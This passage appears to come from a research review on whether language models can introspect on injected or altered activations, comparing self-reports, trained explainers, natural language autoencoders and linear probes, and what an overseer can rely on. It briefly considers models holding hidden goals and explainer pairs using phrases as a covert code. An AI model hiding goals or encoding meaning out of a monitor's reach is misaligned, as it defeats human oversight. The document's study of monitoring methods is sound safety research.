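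An experiment with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer provides more direct evidence that similarity matters. Its activations have more dimensions than the target model's, so it needs a learned map between the two. The explainer's own abilities were the same in both cases, but it scored 12.6 on ordinary activations when the map started out random and 33.8 when researchers first trained the map to make the two models' activations correspond.

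Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations help one model explain another. They still count the results as evidence of privileged access, because a model and its close relatives explain that model better than unrelated models do. But if another model with similar activations does equally well, the advantage isn't exclusive to the model being explained. The patching task might be an exception, but Li and colleagues compared only Qwen and Llama on it. A fair test would need a related model whose activations closely match the target's.

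Li and colleagues trained a model to explain itself, but they kept the target fixed while the explainer's weights changed, so the finished explainer describes the model as it was before this training. The explainer also learns any faults in the method that produced its training data. For example, a patch may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A perfect explainer will correctly predict the result of that patch, and someone might mistake the prediction for an account of how the model ordinarily works.

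Natural language autoencoders don't need labels from patching. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The description has to carry information about the activation, but the two models could use a phrase as a code for something other than its usual meaning, so accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that every statement in the description is true. The description is also an outside reading of the model under study, even if the model that writes it began as a copy.

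### What an overseer can rely on

An overseer who wants to know whether someone has altered a model's activations, and at which sentence, has good reason to use a probe rather than ask the model. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in every comparison described here on OLMo's released model. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, where the models' reports were no better than guessing, a linear probe was right 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. A signal in a model's output can also be easier to miss than one in its activations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, and confidence alone detected alterations with an AUC of 0.647.

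The probe needs labelled examples of the event it is meant to detect. Researchers can easily produce these for injections because they choose where each vector goes, but they can't do the same for a model's own hidden goals, since they don't know when such a goal is present or what it looks like in the activations. A nine-way probe like Rubin and colleagues' also selects a sentence for every text, even an unaltered one, so an overseer would need a separate detector to decide when to use it.

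Knowing the location also leaves the more important questions open. If a probe correctly finds that someone altered the fourth sentence of a document, the overseer still doesn't know what they added or whether it influenced the model's answer. Patching the original activations back in could show whether the answer depends on the change, provided a clean run is available. A model might in principle describe the change if asked an open-ended question, but the evidence that models can do this is much weaker than the evidence that they can locate it.

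Self-reports could still serve as an easily obtained extra warning. An overseer would first have to test them on known interventions, in the same model and with the same wording, because in the experiments with different prompts, a document that made one model more reliable made another worse than chance. Li and colleagues also recommend checking a trained explainer's statements with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

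### What the reports show about the model's knowledge

Whether OLMo has privileged access to the location depends on which outsider it is compared with. Someone who sees only the text cannot tell which sentence was altered, because the words are the same in every trial, so the released model passes this test easily. Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard also allows the outsider to use as much computation as the model does. Rubin and colleagues' probe needs only the first 25 of the model's 64 layers and a small classifier, yet it was more accurate than the model. The model therefore fails the second test, unless one also counts the computation used to train the probe.

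Evidence about what the model knows has to come from its answers and from what those answers depend on. The probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has or lacks knowledge, because a probe could also find the location in an untrained network, which can't report anything.

For the same reason, supplying the location from outside doesn't give a model self-knowledge. A developer could run a probe while the model reads a document and write the result into the prompt. The model could then name the altered sentence almost perfectly, but it would only be repeating the probe's result, including any errors. Zou and colleagues' cross-position patches had a similar effect inside the network, where the model's report followed the signal it received even though no candidate had changed.

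Training on outside labels is different, because the model no longer has the labels when it answers. If a fine-tuned model correctly reports an injection along a direction it never encountered in training, with no clue in the text, its report must depend on its current activations. The fine-tuned model in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* meets that condition. It may have learned only to recognise a disturbance, as a probe does, but it does so within its own processing, and the result determines what it says. Outside information can therefore help a model acquire a limited form of self-knowledge, as long as its later reports don't depend on being given the answers.
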